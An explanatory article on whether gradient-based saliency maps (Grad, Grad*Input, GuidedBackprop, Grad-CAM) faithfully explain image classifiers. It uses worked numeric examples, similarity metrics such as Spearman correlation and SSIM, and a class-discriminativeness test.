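# Do saliency maps faithfully explain neural networks? Grad, Grad*Input, GuidedBackprop and Grad-CAM compared

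## What a saliency map claims, and how two maps are compared

A saliency map is a heat map meant to show which parts of an input led a neural network to its output. For a photograph, the map holds one number per pixel or region, and is usually drawn over the picture with the large numbers in bright colours. Developers use these maps to look for faults in a network, and people who act on its output may want them too. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) gives the example of a doctor who needs to know which features of a pathology image led an algorithm to call it malignant. Four common methods, Grad, Grad*Input, GuidedBackprop and Grad-CAM, all derive their maps from gradients, which measure how strongly a network's output responds to a small change in the input or in a value computed inside the network. Their maps of the same photo can look quite different.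 It is hard to tell whether any of them reflects what the network did, because a map can look convincing and still be wrong.

### From pixels to class scores

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and gives a score to each class on a fixed list. The usual version of ImageNet, a photo collection used in many saliency experiments, has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training images. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, also trained a small digit classifier, which is easier to follow. It learned from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits measuring 28 by 28 pixels, and labelled 99.2 percent of the test digits correctly.

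The digit network calculates its outputs through a series of layers. The first layer has 32 filters, each a 5 by 5 grid of adjustable numbers called weights. Each filter slides across the image. At every position, the network multiplies the 25 weights by the 25 pixel values beneath them, sums the products and adds a constant called the bias. The results form a new grid, called a channel or feature map, with large values wherever the image resembles the filter's pattern. A layer that works this way is called convolutional. The network then applies the ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A pooling step shrinks each channel by reducing every 2 by 2 block to one number. A second convolutional layer builds 64 channels from the first 32, and after more pooling, a layer of 1,024 units feeds the ten outputs.

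Leaving the pooling aside, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write the whole construction in one line:

f(x) = Wᵐ φ(Wᵐ⁻¹ φ(… φ(W¹x + b¹) …) + bᵐ⁻¹) + bᵐ

Here x is the image as a list of numbers, each W holds one layer's weights, each b holds its biases, and φ is the ReLU or a similar function.

The network's outputs are logits, or raw scores. The softmax turns them into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum, so logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Each probability therefore depends on every logit, and the probability of "dog" can rise because the logit for "cat" fell, even if the logit for "dog" stayed the same. A map of a single logit avoids this dependence on the other classes, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature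 Attribution*, take the logit of the target class as the quantity to explain.

The weights start random. Training adjusts them step by step so that the correct class scores higher on the training images, and the gradient gives the direction of each adjustment. Backpropagation computes the gradient by applying the chain rule from the output backwards. For example, a toy network with one unit might compute y = 3 · ReLU(2x − 1). At x = 1 the ReLU receives 1 and passes it on, so the derivative of y with respect to x is 3 × 1 × 2 = 6, and raising x by 0.01 raises y by 0.06. At x = 0 the ReLU receives −1 and outputs zero, and it would still output zero if x changed slightly, so the derivative is 0.

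The same rule holds at every ReLU in a large network. The gradient from the layer above passes through unchanged where the ReLU's input was positive and becomes zero elsewhere. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, gives an example of four units with inputs 1, 0, −1 and −10 and incoming gradients 0.4, 1.1, −0.5 and −0.1. Only the first input is positive, so the outgoing gradients are 0.4, 0, 0 and 0.

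Training needs the gradient with respect to the weights, whereas saliency methods keep the weights fixed and run the backward pass to the image's pixels or, in Grad-CAM, to a convolutional layer.

### What the numbers mean

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, explain a pixel's gradient with a hypothetical example. One pixel's red value rises from 232 to 233, nothing else changes, and the score for "cat" falls from 96.5 to 96.4 percent. The gradient at that pixel is roughly the change in score per unit of red, here −0.1 percentage points. The minus sign means that lowering the red value would raise the score. Testing every pixel of a 224 by 224 photo this way would take about 50,000 runs of the network, whereas backpropagation computes all the gradients in one forward and one backward pass. Many programs then take absolute values and merge the three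 colours before drawing the map, which discards the signs.

Read literally, the resulting map is true by construction, since it gives the rate at which the score would change if each pixel, separately, changed by a tiny amount. A person who sees heat on a dog's head usually draws the stronger conclusion that the network answered "dog" because of the head. Mucsányi and colleagues warn against confusing the two. Removing a head is not a tiny change, and pixels act in combination. For a linear model, the two readings nearly coincide. As Adebayo and colleagues point out, the gradient of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is just (w₁, w₂) for every input, so the map lists the model's own coefficients. A deep network has no such fixed list, since a different set of ReLUs may be active for each image.

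### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

Suppose a network learned to recognize dogs from photos in which nearly every dog stood on a lawn, and it classifies images as "dog" mostly because of the grass. One saliency method neatly outlines the dog, and another highlights the lawn. The outline is plausible, because it looks right to a person, but unfaithful, because the logit hardly depends on those pixels. The lawn map is faithful, though it looks like a mistake. Which map is more useful depends on the task. A developer looking for faults learns from the lawn map that the network may fail on a dog in the snow, while someone who only wants to crop dogs out of photos gets more from the outline.

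Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to humans. The distinction matters most when people act on the explanation. They consider a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation of it, and argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. The same problem can arise with image classifiers. Wang and colleagues describe a network that calls a husky a wolf because of snow in the background. A saliency method that partly redraws its input can still outline the husky, even though the network relied on the snow, and an evaluator who scores maps by whether they highlight the animal would then reward the wrong explanation.

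Better performance by users does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that explains a text model by highlighting random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users come to trust the nicer-looking explanations, catch more of the model's errors and do better at their task, though none of the highlights shows what the model used. Mucsányi and colleagues put more weight on usefulness and hold that a method should ultimately be judged by whether it serves its user's need. That is a view about what to aim for, and it does not refute the example.

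### Testing without a correct map

*Saliency Maps* includes a photo of a dog guarding a copy of the textbook. VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, labelled it "greyhound" with a probability of 35 percent. Grad marked the dog and some areas around the book, while Grad-CAM marked only the area of the book. Grad-CAM may have failed, or the network may have detected something there, but we can't tell which by looking at the picture.

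People cannot supply the correct map because, as Jacovi and Goldberg observe, anyone who understood the model well enough to draw it would not need an explanation. A hand-drawn box around the dog only records where the dog is in the photo, so scoring maps against such boxes measures plausibility. This scoring does not work at all when the network's answer is wrong and the user wants to know why.

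A map assigns a number to each of perhaps 50,000 pixels, but the network produces only one logit for the class. Wang and colleagues note that infinitely many maps therefore fit one prediction unless further constraints are added. Suppose, for example, that the score is x₁ · x₂, with both pixels equal to 1. Setting either pixel to zero removes the whole score, which suggests a credit of 1 for each. But those credits add up to 2 and the score is only 1, which suggests half each. Both answers are reasonable, and they answer different questions. Sarpong and Commey conclude that asking which of two methods is correct is usually ill-posed, because choosing between them means choosing assumptions.

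Researchers can build special cases with a known answer, for instance by printing the class name on every training photo to give the network an easy cue. For ordinary networks and photos, they test a method indirectly, by changing something and checking whether the result is what they would expect if the map were faithful. They might compute the map for another class on the same photo, or replace the network's weights with random numbers and recompute the map. They might also erase the pixels with the highest values in the map and see how far the class score drops. Jacovi and Goldberg justify this last kind of test by treating a heat map as a claim about which parts of the input matter most to the decision.

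An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network, yet Adebayo and colleagues found that its output closely resembled some saliency maps. Choosing another class or scrambling the network's weights does not change the edge detector's output, so a saliency method that behaved the same way could not be explaining what the network learned. Passing these tests does not prove that a method is faithful, because it can respond to every change and still mark the wrong pixels.

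Each test also rests on an assumption about how large the response should be. Two breeds of dog share much of their visual evidence, so their maps may rightly overlap, but nobody knows by how much. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on text models, points out more generally that faithfulness tests are proxies that rest on different assumptions, and that their results can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg add that a determined critic can find a counterexample to almost any method. They want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for particular models and kinds of input, rather than give a yes-or-no answer.

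### Measuring how alike two maps are

Most of these tests end with two maps and the need for a number. The commonest choice is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the pixels and ignores the size of the gaps between them. Give the smallest value in each map rank 1, the next rank 2, and so on. If d is the difference between a pixel's two ranks and n is the number of pixels, then

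ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The table shows two maps of a four-pixel image, A and B, and the negative of A.

| Pixel | A | Rank | B | Rank | −A | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 4 | 0.7 | 4 | −0.8 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 3 | −0.2 | 2 | −0.1 | 2 |
| 3 | −0.3 | 2 | 0.4 | 3 | 0.3 | 3 |
| 4 | −0.6 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 4 |

Between A and B the rank differences are 0, 1, −1 and 0. Their squares add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Between A and −A the differences are 3, 1, −1 and −3. Their squares add up to 20, so ρ = 1 − 120/60 = −1. These are signed correlations. The absolute correlation drops the minus signs before ranking, which makes A and −A identical and gives a correlation of +1, even though the pixels marked as evidence for the class in one map are marked as evidence against it in the other. A and B also have an absolute correlation of +1, although pixels 2 and 3 have opposite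 signs in the two maps.

Taking absolute values causes a second problem when many pixels are zero in both maps. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) compared pairs of random positive maps with 784 values each, the size of an MNIST digit. Once half of the positions were zero in both maps, the correlation exceeded 0.8, although the remaining values were unrelated. The shared zeros are at the bottom of both rankings, which is enough to raise the coefficient. (The short formula doesn't hold when there are ties, so tied pixels share an average rank and ρ is the ordinary correlation of the ranks.) If the signs are kept and positive and negative values are about equally common, the zeros fall in the middle of both rankings and don't have this effect. Nearly 80 percent of a typical MNIST image is black, so the problem arises for any method that gives black pixels a value of zero.

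Users often care only about the brightest part of a map, so Ghorbani and colleagues also count how many of the k most important pixels two maps share. With k = 2 and signs kept, the top pixels are 1 and 2 in map A and 1 and 3 in map B, so the maps share one of two. If pixels are ranked by absolute value instead, the top two are 1 and 4 in both maps, and the overlap is complete. On large images, unrelated maps overlap little by chance. Two such maps of a 224 by 224 photo would share about 20 of their top 1,000 pixels.

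Unlike rank correlation and top-k overlap, the structural similarity index (SSIM) takes into account where pixels lie in relation to each other. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (2021) presents it as a measure of picture quality that multiplies local comparisons of average brightness, contrast and structure. Structure here means how far the two patches get brighter and darker in the same places. A small window slides over both images, and the final score is the average over all positions. According to *Exact Histogram Specification Optimized for Structural Similarity* (2009), SSIM equals 1 for identical images and is very small for uncorrelated ones.

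Adebayo and colleagues compared Grad maps of 50 ImageNet photos with random noise to see what a score near zero means in practice. Signed correlation, absolute correlation and SSIM all averaged less than 0.001 in absolute value. Real maps of the same prediction agree more than that, but often not by much. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six explanation methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation was below 0.5.

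Low similarity between two maps can come from noise as well as from a change of weights. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) proves that the expected size of SSIM is smallest when one of the two maps is uncorrelated noise. A method with very noisy maps will therefore score as highly responsive to a change of weights, even if the new weights did little to lower the similarity. The paper concludes that SSIM scores from a weight-randomization test cannot rank methods, because they mix the effect of the new weights with the noisiness of the maps.

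## How the four methods compute a map

Grad, Grad\*Input, GuidedBackprop and Grad-CAM all run a forward pass and a backward pass through the network. The forward pass computes the logits and stores the value of every unit. The backward pass starts with a signal of 1 at the logit of the chosen class and 0 at every other logit, and carries it back through the layers. The methods differ in what they do to the signal at each ReLU, how far back they carry it, and whether they multiply it by values from the forward pass.

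A network with four input pixels, three hidden units and two classes is small enough to work through by hand. Each hidden unit applies a ReLU to a weighted sum of the pixels, and each logit is a weighted sum of the hidden units' outputs, with no biases. The input image is x = (4, 3, 2, 1).

| Hidden unit | Weights on the four pixels | Value | Weight for class A | Weight for class B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
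| 1 | (1, 3, 5, 7) | 30 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | (0, 0, 1, 3) | 5 | 1 | −2 |
| 3 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 7 | −2 | 1 |

All three units are active because their sums are positive. The logit of A is 30 + 5 − 14 = 21 and the logit of B is 30 − 10 + 7 = 27, so the network predicts B. Unit 1 adds the same amount to both logits. Unit 2 raises the logit of A and lowers that of B, and unit 3 does the opposite.

### Grad

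Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, wanted to rank the pixels of a photo by their influence on a class score. Unlike a linear classifier, a deep network has no fixed weight for each pixel, but near a particular image x₀ a linear function approximates it:

S_c(x) ≈ wᵀx + b, where w = ∂S_c/∂x at x₀

S_c is the logit of class c, and w is the Grad map. In a ReLU network, the approximation is exact until a change in the image switches a ReLU on or off. A colour photo has three values of w per pixel, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value.

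In the small network, the gradient for A is the sum of the table's first two rows minus twice the third, following A's weights, which gives (−1, 1, 6, 10). The same calculation with B's weights gives (2, 4, 3, 1). Raising pixel 4 by 0.1 therefore adds 1 to the logit of A and only 0.1 to the logit of B. Raising pixel 1 lowers the logit of A, because that pixel feeds unit 3, which has a weight of −2 for A. Taking the gradient's absolute value would hide that the effect is negative. For that reason, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) left the absolute-value version out of their comparison in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*.

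Grad measures sensitivity, but Simonyan and colleagues also expected the most sensitive pixels to lie on the object, so they used it to locate objects. They took the top 5 percent of pixels as examples of the object's colours and the bottom 30 percent as examples of the background. A segmentation program then extended the two regions by colour, and they drew a box around the largest piece of foreground. In the 2013 ImageNet localization contest, which allowed five guesses per photo, the method had an error of 46.4 percent, against 29.9 percent for the winner. They had trained the network on class labels alone, so its gradients clearly carry some information about where objects are. However, the error rate, like any score against hand-drawn boxes, measures plausibility.

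Grad maps of photos tend to look grainy, with large and small values side by side. Ancona and colleagues saw this in every gradient-based method they ran on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, while maps made by covering parts of the photo with grey patches were smoother. The graininess makes a map hard to read as a picture of what the network recognized, but it doesn't make the gradient wrong, since the logit may respond very differently to neighbouring pixels.

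### Grad\*Input

Multiplying each gradient by the value of its pixel gives Grad\*Input:

a_i = x_i · ∂S_c/∂x_i

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) reported in *Not Just a Black Box* that this step improved the maps of a network trained on small ImageNet photos. The small example network's maps become (−4, 3, 12, 10) for A and (8, 12, 6, 1) for B. Pixel 4 had the largest gradient for A, but it is dim, so pixel 3 now has the highest value.

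The product measures something different from the gradient, as Ancona and colleagues show with a model of investments. Suppose capital after ten years is 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar should go into the second. But if the investor has put 1,000 dollars into the first and 20 into the second, the products are 1,050 and 200 dollars, which is what each investment contributes to the total. Ancona and colleagues call a method local if it describes the effect of tiny changes around the input, as Grad does, and global if it describes what each feature contributes compared with a baseline.

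Grad\*Input uses a baseline of zero, so each value estimates how far the logit would fall if that pixel became zero. In the small network the estimate is exact, because no unit switches off. Setting pixel 3 to zero lowers unit 1 to 20 and unit 2 to 3, and the logit of A falls from 21 to 9, a drop of 12. In a deep network such a large change usually switches many ReLUs on or off, so the estimate can be far off.

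The programmer also chooses what a pixel value of zero means when preparing the images. In MNIST, zero means black. Many ImageNet networks, including the one trained for *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013), take photos with the average training image subtracted, so zero means the average colour at that position. Grad\*Input then gives a pixel of that colour a score near zero, however sensitive the network is to it.

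#### Why the values add up to the logit

The values for A, −4 + 3 + 12 + 10, add up to 21, and those for B add up to 27. These are exactly the two logits. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove that this holds for every ReLU network without biases. Doubling all the pixels doubles the sum that enters each unit of the first layer. No sum changes sign, so the same ReLUs stay active, their outputs double, and so on up to the logit. More generally, S(kx) = k · S(x) for any positive k. Differentiating both sides with respect to k and then setting k to 1 gives

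Σ x_i · ∂S/∂x_i = S(x)

The left side is the sum of the Grad\*Input map. Under this property, each value in the map is a positive or negative share of the logit, so it has a more definite meaning than a Grad value.

Biases break it. If unit 1 had a bias of −10, its value would be 20 and the logits would be 11 and 17. All units would still be active, so neither the gradients nor the Grad\*Input maps would change, and the maps would still add up to 21 and 27. Srinivas and Fleuret show that the missing part is the sum of each bias times its own gradient:

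S(x) = Σ x_i · ∂S/∂x_i + Σ b_j · ∂S/∂b_j

*On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) adds that this remainder stays constant until a change in the image switches a ReLU on or off. The remainder can be large. Many networks use batch normalization, which rescales each channel with averages gathered during training and so acts partly as an implicit bias. Srinivas and Fleuret found that such implicit biases were often much larger than the explicit ones. A Grad\*Input map for an ordinary photo classifier therefore may not account for the whole logit.

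Biases can also make a Grad\*Input map change sharply when the input barely changes. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a single ReLU with a bias of −10. At an input of 9.99, the output and the credit assigned to the input are both 0. At 10.01, the output is only 0.01, but Grad\*Input assigns 10.01 to the input and −10 to the bias.

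#### Sharing out the logit layer by layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the logit and works backwards, dividing each unit's share among its inputs in proportion to what they added to its sum. In the small network, unit 1 contributes 30 to the logit of A. Pixel 1 supplied 4 of the 30 in that unit, so it receives 4. Unit 3 contributes −14, and pixel 1 supplied 4 of its 7, so it receives −8. The total is −4, the same as in the Grad\*Input map. Shrikumar and colleagues proved in 2016 that the basic rule always gives the same map as Grad\*Input when the activation functions are piecewise linear, as ReLUs are, and the calculation includes the biases. Versions of relevance propagation that use other rules lose this equivalence.

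Grad\*Input maps are usually sharper than Grad maps, but this is weak evidence that they explain the network better. The method multiplies the gradient by the photo, so the photo's own edges and shapes appear in the map. Ancona and colleagues say it is unclear how much of the sharpness comes from these edges and shapes, and Adebayo and colleagues found that the structure of the input dominates the product.

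### When the gradient is zero

Grad and Grad\*Input can both assign 0 to a feature that the output depends on. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the output is 1 and the gradient is 0, so both methods assign x a value of 0, even though x is the only input and setting it to 0 would reduce the output to 0. This is an example of gradient saturation, which *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) defines as the flattening of a model's output around the input.

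Saturation arises when a photo contains more evidence than the network needs. Shrikumar and colleagues (2017) give a two-input example equivalent to y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂). When both inputs are 1, the output is 1 and both gradients are 0. Erasing one input doesn't reveal its role either, because the other keeps the output at 1. A dog photo could behave this way if either the ears or the muzzle were enough for the network to recognize a dog.

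The researchers' 2016 paper includes a test on artificial DNA sequences, where they knew which features mattered. A 200-letter sequence belonged to the positive class only if it contained both GATA and CAGATG. In the sequence they plotted, Grad\*Input missed GATA, while DeepLIFT, their own method, marked both patterns. DeepLIFT compares each unit's value with its value on a neutral reference input, so it can pass credit through a unit whose gradient is zero. One plotted sequence cannot show how often Grad\*Input fails this way, but it shows that the problem is not confined to one-line functions.

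Sundararajan and colleagues propose integrated gradients instead. The method moves in a straight line from a baseline, usually a black image, to the real image, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the change in each pixel:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Here x′ is the baseline. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the input change of 2 gives 1, the whole change in the output. The values always add up to the difference between the outputs for the image and the baseline, with or without biases.

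Srinivas and Fleuret object that, despite this gain, integrated gradients can misrepresent how sensitive the function is to each input. They take a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when neither input exceeds 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both do. Integrated gradients gives the inputs 10 and 6 at (4, 4), but 2.5 and 3.5 at (1.5, 1.5), although the function is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂ at both points. This reversal is a fault only if the values are supposed to measure sensitivity. They are correct as shares of the total change from the baseline, because x₂ contributed more than x₁ at the start of the path. Srinivas and Fleuret prove that no saliency map can, in general, both depend only on the local linear function and contain enough information to recover the output, which rules out a single map that does what both Grad and integrated gradients do.

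### GuidedBackprop

GuidedBackprop grew out of DeconvNet, which Zeiler and Fergus built to show what pattern in a photo excites a given unit, rather than to explain a network's answers. DeconvNet sets every other unit in the layer to zero and then runs the network's operations in reverse. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block, has no true inverse, so DeconvNet records where each maximum was and puts the signal back there. Next it applies a ReLU to the backward signal. Zeiler and Fergus reasoned that a layer's real values are never negative, so their reconstruction shouldn't be either. Finally, it applies the layer's filters flipped vertically and horizontally. Simonyan and colleagues noticed that these steps match ordinary backpropagation except in how they treat ReLUs.

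Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, had trained a network without any pooling, which left DeconvNet with no recorded positions to use. Its pictures of the higher layers came out blurred. They therefore combined the two ways of treating a ReLU. Let z be the number that entered the ReLU on the forward pass and R the signal that reaches it on the backward pass. The signal that continues towards the pixels is

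- Grad: R if z > 0, otherwise 0
- DeconvNet: R if R > 0, otherwise 0
- GuidedBackprop: R if z > 0 and R > 0, otherwise 0

Four units are enough to show every case.

| Forward input z | Backward signal R | Grad | DeconvNet | GuidedBackprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| −4 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the small network, the backward signals for A at the hidden units are (1, 1, −2). GuidedBackprop changes the −2 to 0, so the map is the sum of the weights of units 1 and 2, which is (1, 3, 6, 10). For B, it removes unit 2 and sums the weights of units 1 and 3, which gives (2, 4, 5, 7). DeconvNet would produce the same two maps because every unit is active.

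| Method | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Grad | (−1, 1, 6, 10) | (2, 4, 3, 1) |
| Grad\*Input | (−4, 3, 12, 10) | (8, 12, 6, 1) |
| GuidedBackprop | (1, 3, 6, 10) | (2, 4, 5, 7) |

GuidedBackprop gives pixel 1 a positive value for A, although raising pixel 1 lowers the logit of A. It ranks pixel 4 first for B, while Grad ranks it last, because GuidedBackprop drops the unit through which pixel 4 lowers the logit of B. The GuidedBackprop maps for A and B rank the pixels in the same order.

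Springenberg and colleagues dropped the negative signals because they wanted to see what excites a unit, and negative signals come from units that lower its activation. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) says that a pixel stands out only if it is connected to the output by a path on which every unit is active and every derivative is positive. The algorithm is slightly looser than that, because it checks the total signal at each ReLU and not each path separately. Still, the description is roughly right, and GuidedBackprop shows where the photo contains patterns that excite units that in turn support the output.

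GuidedBackprop's omission of negative signals is more serious for a class score, because evidence against a class helps determine the score. Wang and colleagues call the inability to identify negative influence a clear drawback of both DeconvNet and GuidedBackprop. A GuidedBackprop map can still contain negative numbers, since no ReLU stands between the pixels and the first layer's weights, but it excludes whatever passed through a unit with a negative signal. Saturation also affects GuidedBackprop, because an inactive unit that blocks the gradient also blocks the guided signal.

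Springenberg and colleagues state that neither DeconvNet nor GuidedBackprop computes a true gradient. For example, when a network computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁) and both pixels are positive, the output is x₂ and the gradient is (0, 1). GuidedBackprop discards the negative signal to the unit ReLU(x₁) and gives (1, 1), so it marks x₁, which has no effect on the output. Replacing the network with ReLU(x₂) would leave these outputs the same but change the GuidedBackprop map to (0, 1). Sundararajan and colleagues call a method implementation invariant if it gives identical maps for any two networks with identical outputs. Unlike GuidedBackprop, Grad has this property.

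The argument for GuidedBackprop rested on how clear its maps looked, which does not show that they are faithful. To compare it fairly with DeconvNet, Springenberg and colleagues added max pooling to their network after training, and GuidedBackprop still gave much clearer maps. Because adding pooling late might have put DeconvNet at a disadvantage, they also tried a network trained with pooling from the start and got the same result. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016), in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, also found that GuidedBackprop gave the sharpest maps of the backward methods they ran on VGG-16.

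### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass before it reaches the pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, reasoned that the last convolutional layer offers the best compromise. Its channels respond to complex things such as parts of objects, and they still form a grid that corresponds to positions in the photo, which the fully connected layers after it do not. The method takes an ordinary gradient of the class logit with respect to that layer and averages it over all positions to get one weight per channel:

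α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂S_c/∂A^k_ij

A^k_ij is the value of channel k in row i and column j, and Z is the number of cells in the grid. The map is the weighted sum of the channels, with negative totals set to zero:

L = ReLU(Σ_k α_k · A^k)

In VGG-16 the result is a 14-by-14 grid. Bilinear interpolation, which fills in new points by blending the nearest cells, enlarges it to the size of the photo.

For example, a layer might have two channels and four cells in a row, with values (4, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 4, 0). If one class has channel weights of 1 and −0.5, the weighted sum is (4, 1, −2, 0), and setting negative values to zero gives the map (4, 1, 0, 0). A class with weights −0.5 and 1 gets the map (0, 1, 4, 0). The two maps peak in different places, as we would want if the classes were a cat and a dog sitting side by side. Two related classes, such as two breeds of dog, might have weights of (1,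 0.5) and (0.8, 0.6). Their maps are (4, 3, 2, 0) and (3.2, 2.8, 2.4, 0), which look almost the same. The maps for all classes combine the same channels and differ only in the weights, so similar weights give similar maps.

Roughly speaking, Grad-CAM therefore shows where in the photo the channels that favour this class are active. This is coarser than showing which pixels matter. Each cell of the map for VGG-16 corresponds to a square of 16 by 16 pixels in a photo 224 pixels wide, and its value depends on a much larger patch around that square. When Selvaraju and colleagues used the maps as a starting point for outlining objects, the thin frames of bicycles went unmarked, and they suggest that the low resolution was the cause.

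#### What the final ReLU removes

Selvaraju and colleagues applied the ReLU because they wanted only evidence for the class and expected negative cells to belong to other objects. To test this choice, they drew a box around the brightest region of each map and compared it with ImageNet's hand-drawn boxes. The error was 59.65 percent with the ReLU and 74.98 percent without it. Using DeconvNet's rule in the backward pass raised the error to 83.95 percent. GuidedBackprop's rule lowered it slightly, to 59.14 percent, but made the maps less specific to the class. They note that most ImageNet photos show only one class, so this error is a poor measure of that specificity.

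The ReLU also makes strong evidence against a class look the same as no evidence. In the example above, the first class has −2 in the third cell and 0 in the fourth before the ReLU, and 0 in both after it. To show evidence against a class, Selvaraju and colleagues offer a second map, made by reversing the signs of the channel weights. In the example, the weights become −1 and 0.5, and the resulting map is (0, 0, 2, 0), which marks the third cell as evidence against the class.

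#### What the averaging loses

Averaging the gradients does no harm in a network that averages each channel over all positions and then computes the logits as weighted sums of those averages, because every cell of a channel then has the same gradient. In this case, Grad-CAM gives the same map, up to a constant factor, as class activation mapping (CAM), an earlier method that works only for such networks. *There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020) shows that Grad-CAM is then also equivalent to computing Grad\*Input at the last convolutional layer, adding up the channels at each position and keeping the positive totals. In ResNets, a widely used family of image classifiers built this way, the Grad-CAM values before the ReLU add up to the logit minus the last layer's bias.

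VGG-16 has fully connected layers after its convolutions, so the gradient can vary from cell to cell. Suppose a channel has values (4, 2, 0, 0) and gradients (−1, 1, 2, 2). The average gradient is 1, so the channel adds (4, 2, 0, 0) to the map. The first cell gets the largest value, although increasing its activation would lower the logit. Multiplying each value by its own gradient would have given that cell −4. In a network of this type, Grad-CAM can therefore mark a place that counts against the class, even without any blur.

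The same averaging explains why the method works badly at earlier layers. Selvaraju and colleagues saw the maps get steadily worse as they moved towards the input. According to Rebuffi and colleagues, features in early layers are much less specific to a class, and the gradient's information about the class is in how it varies across positions. Averaging over positions removes that variation.

### Guided Grad-CAM

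Selvaraju and colleagues also wanted a map with both the fine detail of GuidedBackprop and Grad-CAM's ability to tell a cat from a dog. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the two, pixel by pixel, after enlarging the Grad-CAM map:

Guided Grad-CAM = GuidedBackprop × enlarged Grad-CAM

In the Grad-CAM paper's photo of a cat and a dog, the Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" highlights the cat's body as a blurry region. Multiplying this map by the GuidedBackprop map also shows the cat's stripes. Using DeconvNet instead of GuidedBackprop gave similar but noisier pictures.

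Suppose that GuidedBackprop gives (2, 3, 3, 2) for both of two classes, and that Grad-CAM gives (4, 1, 0, 0) for one and (0, 1, 4, 0) for the other. The products, (8, 3, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 12, 0), differ clearly, but only because Grad-CAM selects different parts of the same GuidedBackprop map. With the related classes' Grad-CAM maps, (4, 3, 2, 0) and (3.2, 2.8, 2.4, 0), the products are (8, 9, 6, 0) and (6.4, 8.4, 7.2, 0), so even the selected parts are nearly the same. Shrikumar and colleagues point out in their 2017 paper that the combination, like GuidedBackprop itself, cannot show negative evidence. The network may well have used the stripes in the "tiger cat" map, but they come from GuidedBackprop and are only as trustworthy as its maps.

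## Measuring whether a map depends on the class

Class discriminativeness, which some papers call class sensitivity, is how much a method's map changes when we compute it for a different class on the same input. Suppose a network gives high logits to both "cat" and "dog" for a photo of the two animals together. If a method produces the same map for both classes, the map may well mark pixels that the network uses, but it can't help explain why one logit is higher or why the network confuses the two classes.

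### The test step by step

The test keeps the photo and the network fixed and changes only the class:

1. Choose a photo and two classes.
2. Compute the method's map for each class.
3. Measure how alike the two maps are, for example with Spearman's rank correlation.
4. Repeat this for many photos and average the scores.

A score near 1 means that the choice of class hardly changes the ranking of the pixels, and a lower score means that it changes the ranking more.

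The Grad map for the small network from the previous section is (−1, 1, 6, 10) for class A and (2, 4, 3, 1) for class B, so the ranks are (1, 2, 3, 4) and (2, 4, 3, 1). The squared rank differences are 1, 4, 0 and 9, which add up to 14, so ρ = 1 − 84/60 = −0.4. The same calculation for the other worked maps, with average ranks for ties, gives the rest of the table.

| Method | Map for one class | Map for the other | Signed correlation |
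|---|---|---|---|
| Grad | (−1, 1, 6, 10) | (2, 4, 3, 1) | −0.4 |
| Grad\*Input | (−4, 3, 12, 10) | (8, 12, 6, 1) | −0.6 |
| GuidedBackprop | (1, 3, 6, 10) | (2, 4, 5, 7) | +1 |
| Grad-CAM, opposed classes | (4, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 4, 0) | −0.39 |
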